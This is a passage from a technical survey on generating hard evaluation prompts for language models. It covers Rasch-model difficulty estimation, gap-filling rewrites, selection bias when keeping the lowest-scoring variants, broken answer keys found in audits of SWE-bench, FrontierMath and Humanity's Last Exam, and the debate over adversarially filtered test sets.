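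2. Choose how many skills to add, from none to three, and draw compatible skills in the same way.
3. Run the target 14 times. If the pass rate is clearly too high or too low, give a reward of 0 and drop the item. Otherwise run it 26 more times.
4. For an item that gets all 40 runs, calculate the reward 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the observed pass rate.
5. Credit the reward to the request and divide it among the skills. If the item was too easy, make larger numbers of skills more likely, and if it was too hard, smaller ones.

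The reward is 1 for a pass rate of 0.5, 0.8 for a rate of 0.4 or 0.6, and 0 for a rate of 0 or 1. Here *p* is the share of responses that pass, whereas *Learning What to Practice* uses the same formula for agreement between responses.

An instruction-following item counts as a boundary item if its observed pass rate is between 0.45 and 0.55, or 18 to 22 passes out of 40. An item with a true pass rate of 0.65 still has about a 12% chance of landing in that range. The search normally stops at 50 boundary items.

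#### How well the items matched their targets

Wang and colleagues targeted each of the nine reference models in turn, then ran all the resulting items on all nine models and placed the items on the scale. If the search works, stronger targets should get harder items, and the Rasch model should predict a pass rate near 0.5 for each target on its own items. In the table, the prediction error is the typical gap between a target's predicted and observed pass rates on single items.

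| Behaviour | Rank correlation of ability and item difficulty | Average predicted pass rate, lowest to highest target | Prediction error, lowest to highest target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.47 to 0.83 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Accepting harmless requests | 0.92 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Following instructions | 0.97 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.29 |
| Resisting pressure to agree | 0.97 | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.20 to 0.25 |

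The correlations are high, though each comes from only nine models. They are also slightly circular, because Wang and colleagues set the difficulty of each target's items partly from that target's own responses. When they used only the other eight models' responses, the correlations were still 0.82 to 0.97.

A rank correlation only shows that the order is right, and the results in the other columns are worse. With 40 runs, chance would produce an error of about 0.08, but the smallest error for instruction following is 0.16. Most of the error must come from the Rasch model's assumption that the same items are hard for all models.

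The scale fit worst for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on harmful requests. The search had picked items that this model passed about half the time, but the scale predicted a pass rate of 83%. The items were evidently much harder for it than for other models of similar ability. In instruction following, the scale predicted that Qwen2.5-72B would pass its own boundary items 35% of the time. An evaluator can still use such items to test the model they were picked for, but their position on the shared scale is doubtful.

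#### Models beyond the scale

A new model first answers five items spread across the difficulty range. An adaptive test then picks the most informative items, with 40 runs for each, until the estimated ability settles. If the estimate is clearly outside the range of the reference models, the program extends the scale:

1. It searches for about 50 boundary items for the new model.
2. The nine reference models answer each of these up to 40 times, which takes about 18,000 responses.
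3. With the reference models' abilities fixed, the program finds the difficulty that best explains the results on each new item.
4. With all difficulties fixed, it estimates the new model's ability again.

Wang and colleagues tried this on five small models from families that were not among the nine. The new model was out of range in 7 of the 20 combinations of model and behaviour. Falcon-H1R-7B was out of range on all four behaviours, above it on three and below it on accepting harmless requests. The study included none of the strongest current models, but they are presumably well outside the range if a model with 7 billion parameters can be.

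Inside the range, the quick adaptive test was only moderately accurate. For instruction following, its estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by 0.24 logits on average, which near the boundary is a difference of about 0.06 in the pass rate. For one model the difference was 0.5 logits, or about 0.12 in the pass rate.

The extended scale gave usable but less certain estimates for models outside the reference models' ability range. In instruction following, the reference models ranged from −1.25 to 0.96, and the full bank put Falcon-H1R-7B at 1.38. With the new items added, its estimated ability was 1.76 using the whole bank and 1.99 using only the items from the adaptive test. The reported standard errors, 0.03 and 0.04, are far smaller than the difference between those two estimates because their calculation assumes the item difficulties are exact.

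The information formula shows why extending the scale gets harder the further it goes beyond the reference models. On refusing harmful requests, Falcon-H1R-7B scored about 3.3, while the best reference model scored 1.05. If Falcon-H1R-7B passes an item half the time, the best reference model should pass it about 10% of the time, and the others less often. Each of their runs then provides little information about the item's difficulty, so the scale is least reliable in the newly extended range. Adding a stronger reference model would help more than adding runs.

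### Filling a gap at a chosen difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, target any difficulty at which a test set has too few items, not only one model's boundary. They measured the difficulty of every item in 25 popular test sets, mostly with 12 models of 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, and rescaled each set from 0 (its easiest item) to 1 (its hardest). They then looked for *gaps*, which are stretches of the scale with no items.

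AIME24, a 30-problem mathematics competition that developers often use to track training, has a largest gap of 0.18, and its five largest gaps together cover half of the scale. A large number of items doesn't by itself prevent large gaps, since the programming test HumanEval has 164 items and a gap of 0.17.

Their program, BenchFill, aims for the middle of a gap. Suppose that a test set has items at 0.46 and 0.64 and nothing in between, so the target is 0.55. The program works in rounds:

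1. It picks the four stored items whose measured difficulties are closest to 0.55.
2. A language model rewrites each of them four times. Its prompt contains the target difficulty and up to 16 other items with their measured difficulties, some easier than the target and some harder.
3. Another language model checks the answer to each rewrite.
4. The 12 models answer the valid rewrites. With the models' abilities fixed, the program calculates each rewrite's difficulty and stores it for the next round.

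Rewriting stops when a rewrite is within 0.01 of the target, or after eight rounds. At least three human experts then check the closest rewrite before it is added to the test set.

Sun and colleagues filled three gaps in each of eight test sets. The selected items were on average 0.005 away from their targets. A simpler method made the same number of rewrites, but it started from four randomly chosen items and never rewrote an earlier rewrite. Its items were on average 0.048 away. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the averages were 0.007 for the first method and 0.036 for the simpler one.

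This comparison is fairer than the one for HARDEN, where the search had many more attempts than the competing methods. But it does not show which part of the method helps. Much of the gain may come from starting with items already near the target rather than from repeated rounds.

The reported distances are also smaller than the measurement error. On IFEval, the program estimates a rewrite's difficulty from 48 runs, four on each of 12 models. The information per run is at most 0.25, so the total is at most 12 and the standard error is at least 0.29 logits. Even if the difficulties in IFEval spanned ten logits, that error would be about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, four times the reported distance. The rewrites' true difficulty is probably further from the target than their estimated difficulty.

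It is also unclear how much gaps in difficulty matter. Under the Rasch model, which Sun and colleagues use to measure difficulty, a higher ability raises the pass rate on every item, so a model in the middle of a gap still gets informative results from the items on either side. If those items are one logit away, each run gives 79% as much information as a run on a perfectly matched item, and at two logits 42%. Sun and colleagues prove that a test set may miss an improvement confined to a stretch of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, however many runs it gets, but improvements can't be that local under the Rasch model. Filling gaps is therefore most useful when they are several logits wide, or when models improve in ways the Rasch model does not describe.

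### Can a language model judge difficulty?

All these methods need thousands of runs. Asking a language model how hard an item is would take far less compute, but there is only weak evidence that its judgement is accurate.

Sun and colleagues cite one direct test, from the collection Easy2Hard-Bench, in which people judged which of two items was harder. Difficulty labels calculated from measured results agreed with these judgments better than labels from GPT-4 did. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one may judge better. Human opinion also need not match a target's pass rate. People would surely call the large multiplication harder than the question about the 12-year-old oven, but some targets may fail the oven question more often.

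Comparisons with measured pass rates are less direct, but they also give little reason to trust difficulty labels. Islam and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write hard machine-learning questions, and it answered most of them correctly. In the study by Hui and colleagues, the "very hard" ratings did not distinguish demanding instructions from muddled ones.

In the simpler method compared with BenchFill, a model rewrote each item after receiving its current difficulty and the target difficulty as numbers. The model often made dozens of attempts, and the program kept the one whose measured difficulty was closest to the target. On a set of Chinese college-entrance mathematics problems, the selected items still missed the target by 0.15 on average, about a seventh of the whole scale. The model could write harder or easier versions, but it could not reliably judge the size of the change.

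The poor fits in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation show that models disagree about which items are hard, so no difficulty label can be right for every target model. An evaluator can still use labels to decide which candidates to run first. To check the labels, the evaluator could run the target on a random sample of items from each level and see whether pass rates fall as the labelled difficulty rises. Checking only the items labelled "hard" would not reveal whether the "easy" ones are any easier. Size parameters in a template need the same check.

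### The lowest of many scores

When an evaluator measures every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest score, that candidate can look harder than it is. Suppose a search produces 44 variants of a question, as many as HARDEN tries, and all of them have a true pass rate of 0.70. If the evaluator runs each variant ten times and selects the one with the fewest passes, its measured pass rate will almost certainly be below 0.70, even though it is no harder than the others.

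A single variant has about a 4.7% chance of passing four times or fewer. The chance that all 44 pass at least five times is 0.953⁴⁴, or about 0.12, so in 88% of such searches the lowest observed rate is 0.4 or less. To get the average, let *F*(*k*) be the chance that one variant passes *k* times or fewer. The expected lowest number of passes is the sum of (1 − *F*(*k*))⁴⁴ for *k* from 0 to 9:

1.00 + 0.99 + 0.93 + 0.63 + 0.12 + … ≈ 3.7.

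The lowest observed pass rate is therefore about 0.37 on average, so an evaluator who picks that variant would seem to have nearly halved the pass rate, even though the variants are identical.

| Variants, all with a true pass rate of 0.70 | Average lowest rate, 10 runs each | Average lowest rate, 40 runs each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 44 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

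More runs reduce the bias but don't remove it, and more variants make it worse. Real variants differ in difficulty, so their scores reflect those differences as well as noise, but the noise can hide the hardest variant. If 43 variants have a true pass rate of 0.70 and one has 0.40, the hard one alone gets the lowest score only about a third of the time. Otherwise, an ordinary variant ties with it or scores lower, and a search that builds on the lowest-scoring variants may mutate the wrong prompt.

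The remedy is to run the selected prompt again and report only the new result. The new runs played no part in the selection, so the selection did not bias them. With 40 fresh runs, the variant that scored 0.37 would usually score between 0.55 and 0.85. The evaluator should not pool the old runs with the new ones, because ten runs at 0.37 and 40 at 0.70 average 0.63, which is still too low.

An evaluator who can't run every variant 40 times can run each one ten times, then give the five with the lowest pass rates 40 fresh runs each. Picking the lowest of those five brings back some of the bias. If all five have a true pass rate of 0.70, the lowest will score 0.61 on average, as in the table, so the chosen variant needs another fresh batch of runs before anyone reports its pass rate.

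BenchFill's choice of the rewrite closest to a target difficulty has a similar effect, since a rewrite can land close by luck. Seed selection does too. If an evaluator starts only from questions that the target model passed ten times out of ten, some of them will have true pass rates of 0.8 or 0.9, and their scores will fall on a second test even with the same wording. Scoring both the seed and the variant on fresh runs corrects for both kinds of luck.

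## Whether a selected prompt is a fair test

Rerunning a prompt can show that the target model failed it by chance, but not that the answer key is wrong, because the model will fail that prompt every time. An evaluator who keeps only failed prompts therefore ends up with a much higher share of faulty ones than the generator produced. Selection also distorts comparisons between models, because prompts chosen because one model failed them are harder for that model than for others.

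### How failures collect broken items

Suppose a generator produces 2,000 candidates and 5% have a wrong answer key, about the share of broken items that Vendrow and colleagues found in GSM8K. The target model fails 95% of the broken items and 10% of the sound ones. If only the failed items are retained, 95 are broken and 190 are sound, so one third of the retained items are broken.

In general, if *b* is the share of broken candidates, and the target fails a share *f*₁ of the broken items and *f*₂ of the sound ones, then

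broken share of failures = *b f*₁ / (*b f*₁ + (1 − *b*) *f*₂).

The table keeps the same 2,000 candidates and changes only how often the target fails sound items.

| Failure rate on sound items | Sound failures | Broken failures | Broken share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 570 | 95 | 14% |
| 10% | 190 | 95 | 33% |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 1% | 19 | 95 | 83% |

The problem gets worse as the target model improves, so a validity check that was good enough for one model may be far too weak for its successor.

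*Adversarial NLI* reports real figures for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. On 29.7% of first-round examples, the model's answer differed from that of the crowdworker who wrote the statement. Other people confirmed an error on only 18.3% of examples, so 38% of the apparent errors were unconfirmed. In the second round, against a stronger model, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, so 51% were unconfirmed. The increase fits the formula, though the crowdworkers also had more attempts per text in the second round and may have grown less careful.

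### When the judge is wrong

A judge model that sometimes fails a good response causes the same problem, even if every item is sound. Suppose the target responds badly to 200 of 2,000 scenarios, and the judge fails 90% of the bad responses but also 5% of the good ones. It fails 180 bad responses and 90 good ones, so a third of the recorded failures are the judge's mistakes. In a far more extreme case, reported by Moshood and colleagues, reviewers confirmed only 19 of 312 flagged responses.

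If the mistakes are random, requiring a second judge to agree removes most of them. Two independent judges with these error rates would both mark 162 of the bad responses as failures, but only four or five of the good ones.

Systematic mistakes are harder to remove, because the same judge would repeat them on a second reading. If the judge in the flattery test treated any apology as the target withdrawing its criticism, a search would favour bakers who sound hurt, because they draw apologies. It would then select many conversations in which the target apologised but stood by its criticism.

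Grading errors can also affect which questions are selected for a test. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, included a question only if Claude Haiku 4.5 covered at most 60% of the facts on a checklist, averaged over five attempts. Gemini Flash 3.5 graded the responses against the checklist. If Gemini missed a fact that Claude had put in different words, the question would look harder than it was and be more likely to be included. Using a grader from another model family guards against a model's leniency towards its own responses, but it doesn't prevent this error.

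### What audits have found

Several audits in 2026 found many broken items in well-known test sets. The percentages they reported aren't comparable because each audit chose its items differently.

#### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of a problem, and its solution must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't, such as a function named *get_annotation*. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.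 For example, one task had tests for three bugs but described only one of them.

The 59.4% figure is the share of broken tasks among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed, which were the only ones the engineers examined. The formula predicts that faults will be more common among such tasks. The 82 broken tasks are 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher, but o3 reliably solved the other 362 tasks, so few of those can be impossible.

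Reliable success doesn't completely rule out a fault in the task, because a model may have memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Only those received a closer review. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. Human engineers, with five reviewing each flagged task, found 249.

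These are 27% and 34% of all 731 tasks, and OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. All three figures rest on the assumption that the filter missed nothing. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set by one person, who judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower at least partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass.

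An evaluator who looks only at failures will rarely notice lenient tests, because they let wrong solutions pass. The engineers most often chose lenient tests as the fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Frontier models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failed tasks. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents called broken.

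#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. At its release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) assumed 10% to be cautious. Models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that more runs would raise this to 70% at most. Subtracting the 10% with errors from the remaining 30% left about 20% of problems that seemed sound but out of reach.

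More runs could not have tested that conclusion. Epoch AI had GPT-5 attempt ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each, and none of its answers matched the answer key. A very hard problem would produce this result, but so would a wrong key.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a new version in June, after a human review. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The hardest tier had a similar rate, with changes to 19 of its 50 problems.

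Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". All scores were higher on the new version, but the ranking of models stayed similar, presumably because a wrong answer key lowers every good model's score by about the same amount. Claude Fable 5 led at the time with 87% on the lower tiers. Better models account for part of the progress since October 2025, but the 20% of problems earlier estimated to be out of reach must also have included many faulty ones.

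#### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) collected difficult questions from experts and screened them against models. The organisers instructed reviewers to score a question 0 if it wasn't complex enough and AI models could answer it correctly. Because a question could confuse models without testing advanced knowledge, they also added two rounds of human review. Reviewers learned that models often got a question right once its formulas were better formatted or an image was converted to text, so some of the apparent difficulty came only from presentation.

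The exam still contained errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, 16 of which had a wrong or physically impossible reference answer. The researchers had picked text-only questions that had exact answers and needed several steps of reasoning, so the 16% error rate can't be generalized to the whole exam, or even to all its physics questions.

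| Test set | Items reviewed closely | How the auditors chose them | Faulty items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | o3 did not solve them consistently | 82 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | An automatic filter flagged them | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review of the set, then human review | No selection by model failure reported | 147 of 350 |
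| Humanity's Last Exam | 99 physics questions | Text only, exact answer, several steps | 16 |

### Finding wrong keys from many models' answers

Under the Rasch model, a stronger language model is more likely than a weaker one to pass any given item. A wrong answer key can reverse this. Suppose the festival question is multiple choice and its key lists Thursday instead of Wednesday, the correct answer. Weaker models that leave out the first day when counting will pass, while stronger models that count correctly will fail.

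Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to look for wrong keys. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven test sets. Some sets ask factual questions, and others ask which of several responses is best. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted a curve with two extra numbers,

*p* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *β*))),

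where *c* is the pass rate of an extremely weak model and *d* that of an extremely strong one. They fitted every item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, greater ability seems to lead models away from the key, and the method flags the item.

The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 then labelled which answer keys were wrong, drawing on the judgements of several strong models. By these labels, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key, excluding items without a clear answer. Of all 874, 81% had either a wrong key or no clear answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Because so many items were unflagged, that 3% amounts to roughly 550 items, compared with about 710 correctly flagged, so the method missed a large share of the faulty items.

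These figures may overstate how well the method works, because strong models supplied both the evidence about the items and the final judgments. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but strong models may all make the same mistake. Land and Bikel also read the top items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld the answer key for an item that had no clear answer.

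The method can also flag an item whose answer key is correct. If the correct answer is Wednesday, weak models guess at random among the days, and strong models all answer Thursday, accuracy falls as models get stronger, just as it would with a wrong key. Evaluators who search for hard prompts want such items because they reveal an error that stronger models share. Land and Bikel therefore describe the flagged items as a queue for review, not as corrections.

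A simpler score, based on how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key, was almost as good. Of the 200 items it ranked most suspicious, 91.5% had wrong keys. Both methods need many models. With only seven, the share of wrong keys among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 71% for the curves and from 89% to 75% for the simpler score.

A model's agreement with wrong answer keys is a reason to look for leaked answers, as is GPT-5.2's success on nearly impossible programming tasks. On the test sets about preferred responses, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the apparently wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the test data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these tests.

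### What each check catches

| Check | Faults it can catch | Faults it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executable answer or test | Arithmetic slips, disputes over the form of an answer | Code that solves a different problem, tests that reject valid solutions |
| Independent solvers | Keys that contradict a solution several solvers reach | Mistakes the solvers share, items that none of them can solve |
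| Expert review | Unclear wording, missing information, invalid reasoning | Subtle errors in long solutions |
| Meaning-preservation check | Edits that change the correct answer | Faults already present in the seed |

FrontierMath shows that problems can be faulty even when a program checks the answers. A model submits a short Python function, and the program compares its output with the answer key. This makes grading precise, but nearly half the problems still needed correction or removal. The programming tasks had the same weakness, since their tests ran without trouble but checked for the wrong requirements.

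Independent solvers are useful for deciding which items to review. If three models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a person should check the item. Discarding every item on which solvers disagree with the key would remove the sound items that strong models fail.

Expert review has a mixed record. Three experts had approved each task in SWE-bench Verified before the audit found 82 faulty ones, and most participants in HARDEN's human study accepted variants that its automatic check had rejected. The later audits had an advantage because reviewers of SWE-bench Pro could study how models had failed. When a few dozen solutions all fail over the same function name, which the task never mentions, reviewers can spot a fault that is easy to miss when reading the task alone.

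More review also leaves fewer items. *FrontierScience* (2026) started with over 500 short problems and over 200 research tasks. At least one independent expert reviewed each short problem, and at least two reviewed each research task because the scoring guides for open-ended work are less precise. After a final review, the public set contained 100 problems and 60 tasks.

A meaning-preservation check tests only whether the edit changed the prompt's meaning. If the answer key was wrong for the original prompt, it is also wrong for every faithful paraphrase. Land and Bikel found the same problem on a larger scale, where mistakes from older test sets reappeared in newer ones whose makers had not rechecked them.

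Experts can remove most wrong keys by reviewing the failures instead of every candidate. In the opening example, the 285 failures include 95 of the 100 broken items, and reviewing them takes about a seventh of the work of reviewing all 2,000. A random sample of passes should be mixed in with the failures. It can reveal lenient tests, and it keeps reviewers from assuming that every item is flawed.

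### Equally good models with unequal scores

Even a set without a single broken item can be unfair. Take two models, A and B, that each fail 200 of 1,000 sound items and share 100 of those failures. If an evaluator keeps the 200 items that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. Keeping B's failures would reverse the result. (Fresh runs would lift the 0% a little if some of the failures were bad luck, but most of the gap would remain.)

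*Adversarial NLI* shows the effect in its scores for three language models from 2018 and 2019, all trained on the same data. Writers wrote the first round of items to fool BERT and the next two rounds to fool RoBERTa. They did not target XLNet. MNLI is an ordinary test set for the same task.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
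| BERT | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

RoBERTa is 16 points ahead of BERT in the first round but less than one point ahead in the others, where XLNet overtakes RoBERTa. Each test had only 1,000 to 1,200 items, so XLNet's lead in the second round could be due to chance, but the drop in RoBERTa's lead over BERT is too large to be.

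Phang and colleagues measured the effect by running their filter with each of 18 models. The filter took a model's numerical representation of each item, trained many simple classifiers on random samples of these representations, and removed the items that the classifiers usually got right.

Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%. Every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was used to filter the items, except the weakest models, which were already near the bottom. Some of the other changes in ranking were probably noise, because the scores were so close that a few items could change the order.

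The stronger the model behind the filter, the more the filter favored disputed items. People can disagree about an item without anyone being careless. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some pedants and officials have said yes. If a set is full of such items, a model's score depends on how well it guesses the majority's reading.

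The models in that study are obsolete, but current test sets have the same bias. *FrontierScience* left out some tasks that OpenAI's internal models had solved, and warns that the test is probably biased against those models. The difficulty filter in *EuroExec* should likewise disadvantage Claude Haiku 4.5, and perhaps other Claude models.

### The argument over adversarial test sets

Bowman and Dahl think that a test set doesn't have to be one that current models fail in order to be good, and that such failure isn't enough to make it good. They note that for any model that makes mistakes, someone could build a test from only those mistakes. They also worry about incentives, because a developer can get the top score on such a test with a model that is different but no better. In the example with A and B, suppose B's developer trains it on unusual data, so that it still fails 200 items but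 shares only 50 of those failures with A. B's score on the items A fails then rises from 50% to 75%.

Their other main objection is that selection removes items that need skills the filtering model has already mastered. A new model that lacked one of those skills would not score lower for it.

Bowman and Dahl prefer ordinary test sets that are carefully labeled and have either harder items or far more of them. They say a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

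In contrast, *Adversarial NLI* defends testing models on examples chosen because a model got them wrong. Ordinary test sets were becoming useless within a year or two, and models were scoring well on them by exploiting statistical patterns in the wording. Writers without special training could still produce a confirmed model error in less than five minutes on average. New rounds of writing can make the test hard again whenever models improve. Later rounds were also harder for every type of model tested, which suggests that the writers had found weaknesses that were not specific to one system.

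In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labelled each item in the development sets of all three rounds by hand with the kinds of inference it requires. With such labels, an evaluator can compare models on one kind of inference at a time, and might find some of the gaps in coverage that worry Bowman and Dahl.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Finding an error took five minutes, which is good evidence that high scores had exaggerated what the models could do. But the table of scores supports Bowman and Dahl on rankings, because anyone who saw only the later rounds would have thought BERT and RoBERTa were about equally good.

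### Selecting against several models

As one remedy, Kiela and colleagues proposed selecting prompts against a panel of models. Suppose a third model, C, also fails 200 of the 1,000 items. Each pair of models shares 100 failures, and all three share 60.

| Items kept | Number | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All items | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A fails | 200 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| A and B both fail | 100 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
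| A or B fails | 300 | 33% | 33% | 53% |

A panel makes the test fair between A and B, but it still favors C, which is no better than the others but looks much better under either rule. Adding C to the panel would fix this until somebody released a fourth model. When evaluators screen a test set once and use it for years, as with Humanity's Last Exam, later models have the same advantage as C, and some of the apparent progress may come from making different mistakes from the models used for screening.

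The members of the panel also have to differ, because a panel from one family behaves much like a single model. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, the writers faced several copies of RoBERTa with different random starting points, and the program picked one for each attempt. RoBERTa still scored 19% and 20% on those rounds before training on them, well below the 33% expected from guessing.

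Requiring every panel member to fail an item raises the share of broken items among those selected. All models fail a River Crossing puzzle that has no solution, for example. In the opening example, if a second model is as good as the first and shares half of its failures on sound items, both fail 95 sound items and about 90 broken ones, so the broken share rises from a third to nearly half. Phang and colleagues expect a panel to reduce the unfairness to any one model and perhaps to make the rankings more stable. They don't expect it to remove the excess of ambiguous items, on which people disagree, because every filter they tried had selected those.

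Another way to compare two models is to score each on the other's failures. If A fails *F*ᴬ items, B fails *F*ᴮ and they share *S*, then

A's score = 1 − *S* / *F*ᴮ and B's score = 1 − *S* / *F*ᴬ.

Two equally good models get equal scores. If two models share any failures, the one with fewer failures overall scores higher. For example, if A fails 100 items, B fails 200 and they share 50, A scores 75% on B's failures and B scores 50% on A's. Bowman and Dahl suggest occasionally running a similar contest alongside ordinary tests to compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each system.

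The formula works when the evaluator tests both models on the same pool and keeps all of their failures, or a random sample of them. A search doesn't sample at random. If the search against A settles on an error that only A makes, B will score well on those items even if it is the weaker model.

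## Whether hard prompts find failures that benchmarks miss

Searching for prompts that one model fails may uncover weaknesses that a standard benchmark doesn't show, even though it is a poor way to rank that model against others. Finding many such prompts isn't enough to prove that the benchmark missed those weaknesses.

### What counts as a missed failure

Suppose a model fails the festival question on a benchmark because it leaves out one end of the count. A search then finds three more failures. The model says the road has 9 lamps, reads "half a dozen" as five, and doesn't answer −11 when asked how many rolls a shop has left.

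Only the half-dozen error could be a failure the benchmark missed. The lamps error is the festival error in a new setting, and the −11 item is broken. The half-dozen error counts only if the model repeats it on fresh runs and no benchmark failure has the same cause.

The budget matters too, as it did with HARDEN. Suppose a search finds 200 failures with six causes. If a language model writes as many questions as the search did, at random and without feedback from the target, and gets 100 failures with the same six causes, the search has found more failures but no new causes. A failure therefore counts as missed by the benchmark only if it is a valid, repeatable error of a kind absent from the benchmark's failures, and the search found it with no larger budget than random generation had.

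### Broad and local search in ProbeLLM

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to show that a search finds failures that benchmarks miss. Its program starts from questions the target model failed in five benchmarks: MMLU, SuperGLUE (reading and inference), MBPP (short Python tasks), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions). It then tries 100 new questions for each benchmark, or 500 per target model.

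The new questions form two trees, in which each question branches off an earlier one. For the broad tree, the program groups earlier questions by similarity, gives the generator the most central question from each group and asks for a new question on a different topic. For the local tree, the generator changes details of an earlier question but keeps its topic. Starting from the festival question, the generator might write about a 12-day festival that starts on a Tuesday for the local tree, and about chemistry for the broad tree.

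To decide where to add the next question, the program scores the branches. Let *N*(*v*) be the number of new questions that have grown from question *v* and its branches, *E*(*v*) the number of those that the target failed, and *u* the question that *v* branched off. The score of *v* is

*E*(*v*) / *N*(*v*) + *β* √(log *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*)).

The fraction is the failure rate so far. The square root is a bonus for branches with few tries, and *β* sets its size. The program starts at the top and takes the highest-scoring branch at each step until it reaches a question with room for another below it. It uses the same rule to choose between the broad and the local tree.

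Suppose 20 questions come from *u*, including ten from branch A, with six failures, and two from branch B, with one failure. With *β* = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15 and B scores 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72, so the program tries B, the less tested branch. With *β* = 0.1, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.62, so the program tries A.

The score counts every failure equally, so the tenth festival question that the target gets wrong raises it as much as the first question of the half-dozen type. Huang and colleagues also define a better goal, which adds up the failures across all failure modes but stops counting failures in a mode once it has enough examples. That goal influenced the design, but the program doesn't calculate it during the search.

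### Answer keys and groups

In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 writes the questions. It can run Python code and search the web to build a question and work out its answer key. If its code fails, it gets up to three more tries before the program drops the question. GPT-5.2 also judges whether the target's response matches the key.

After the search, GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failed response. The program joins this description to the question, embeds the combined text, and groups the embeddings with HDBSCAN, which leaves out isolated failures.

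A language model then describes what the failures in each group have in common. For larger groups, it receives a few central failures and a few from the edge, with each edge failure paired with the most similar question that the target got right. These pairs can show where an error stops, as the question about 9 days after a Monday does for the festival. But the program picks both questions from those it already has, so they may differ in several ways at once.

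### What ProbeLLM found

The 12 target models' failure rates on the new questions ranged from 31% (gpt-oss-20b, starting from SuperGLUE) to 90% (Llama-3.1-8B, starting from MBPP). The search starts from known failures and keeps returning to the branches that produce more failures, so these rates don't show that the benchmarks missed anything.

The stronger evidence is the number of groups of failures. The table compares the groups from the benchmarks with those from ProbeLLM. The last two columns show the number of groups multiplied by their average size.

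| Target model | Benchmark groups | ProbeLLM groups | Failures in benchmark groups | Failures in ProbeLLM groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4 | 10 | 121 | 108 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 19 | 241 | 239 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 | 228 | 149 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 18 | 150 | 191 |

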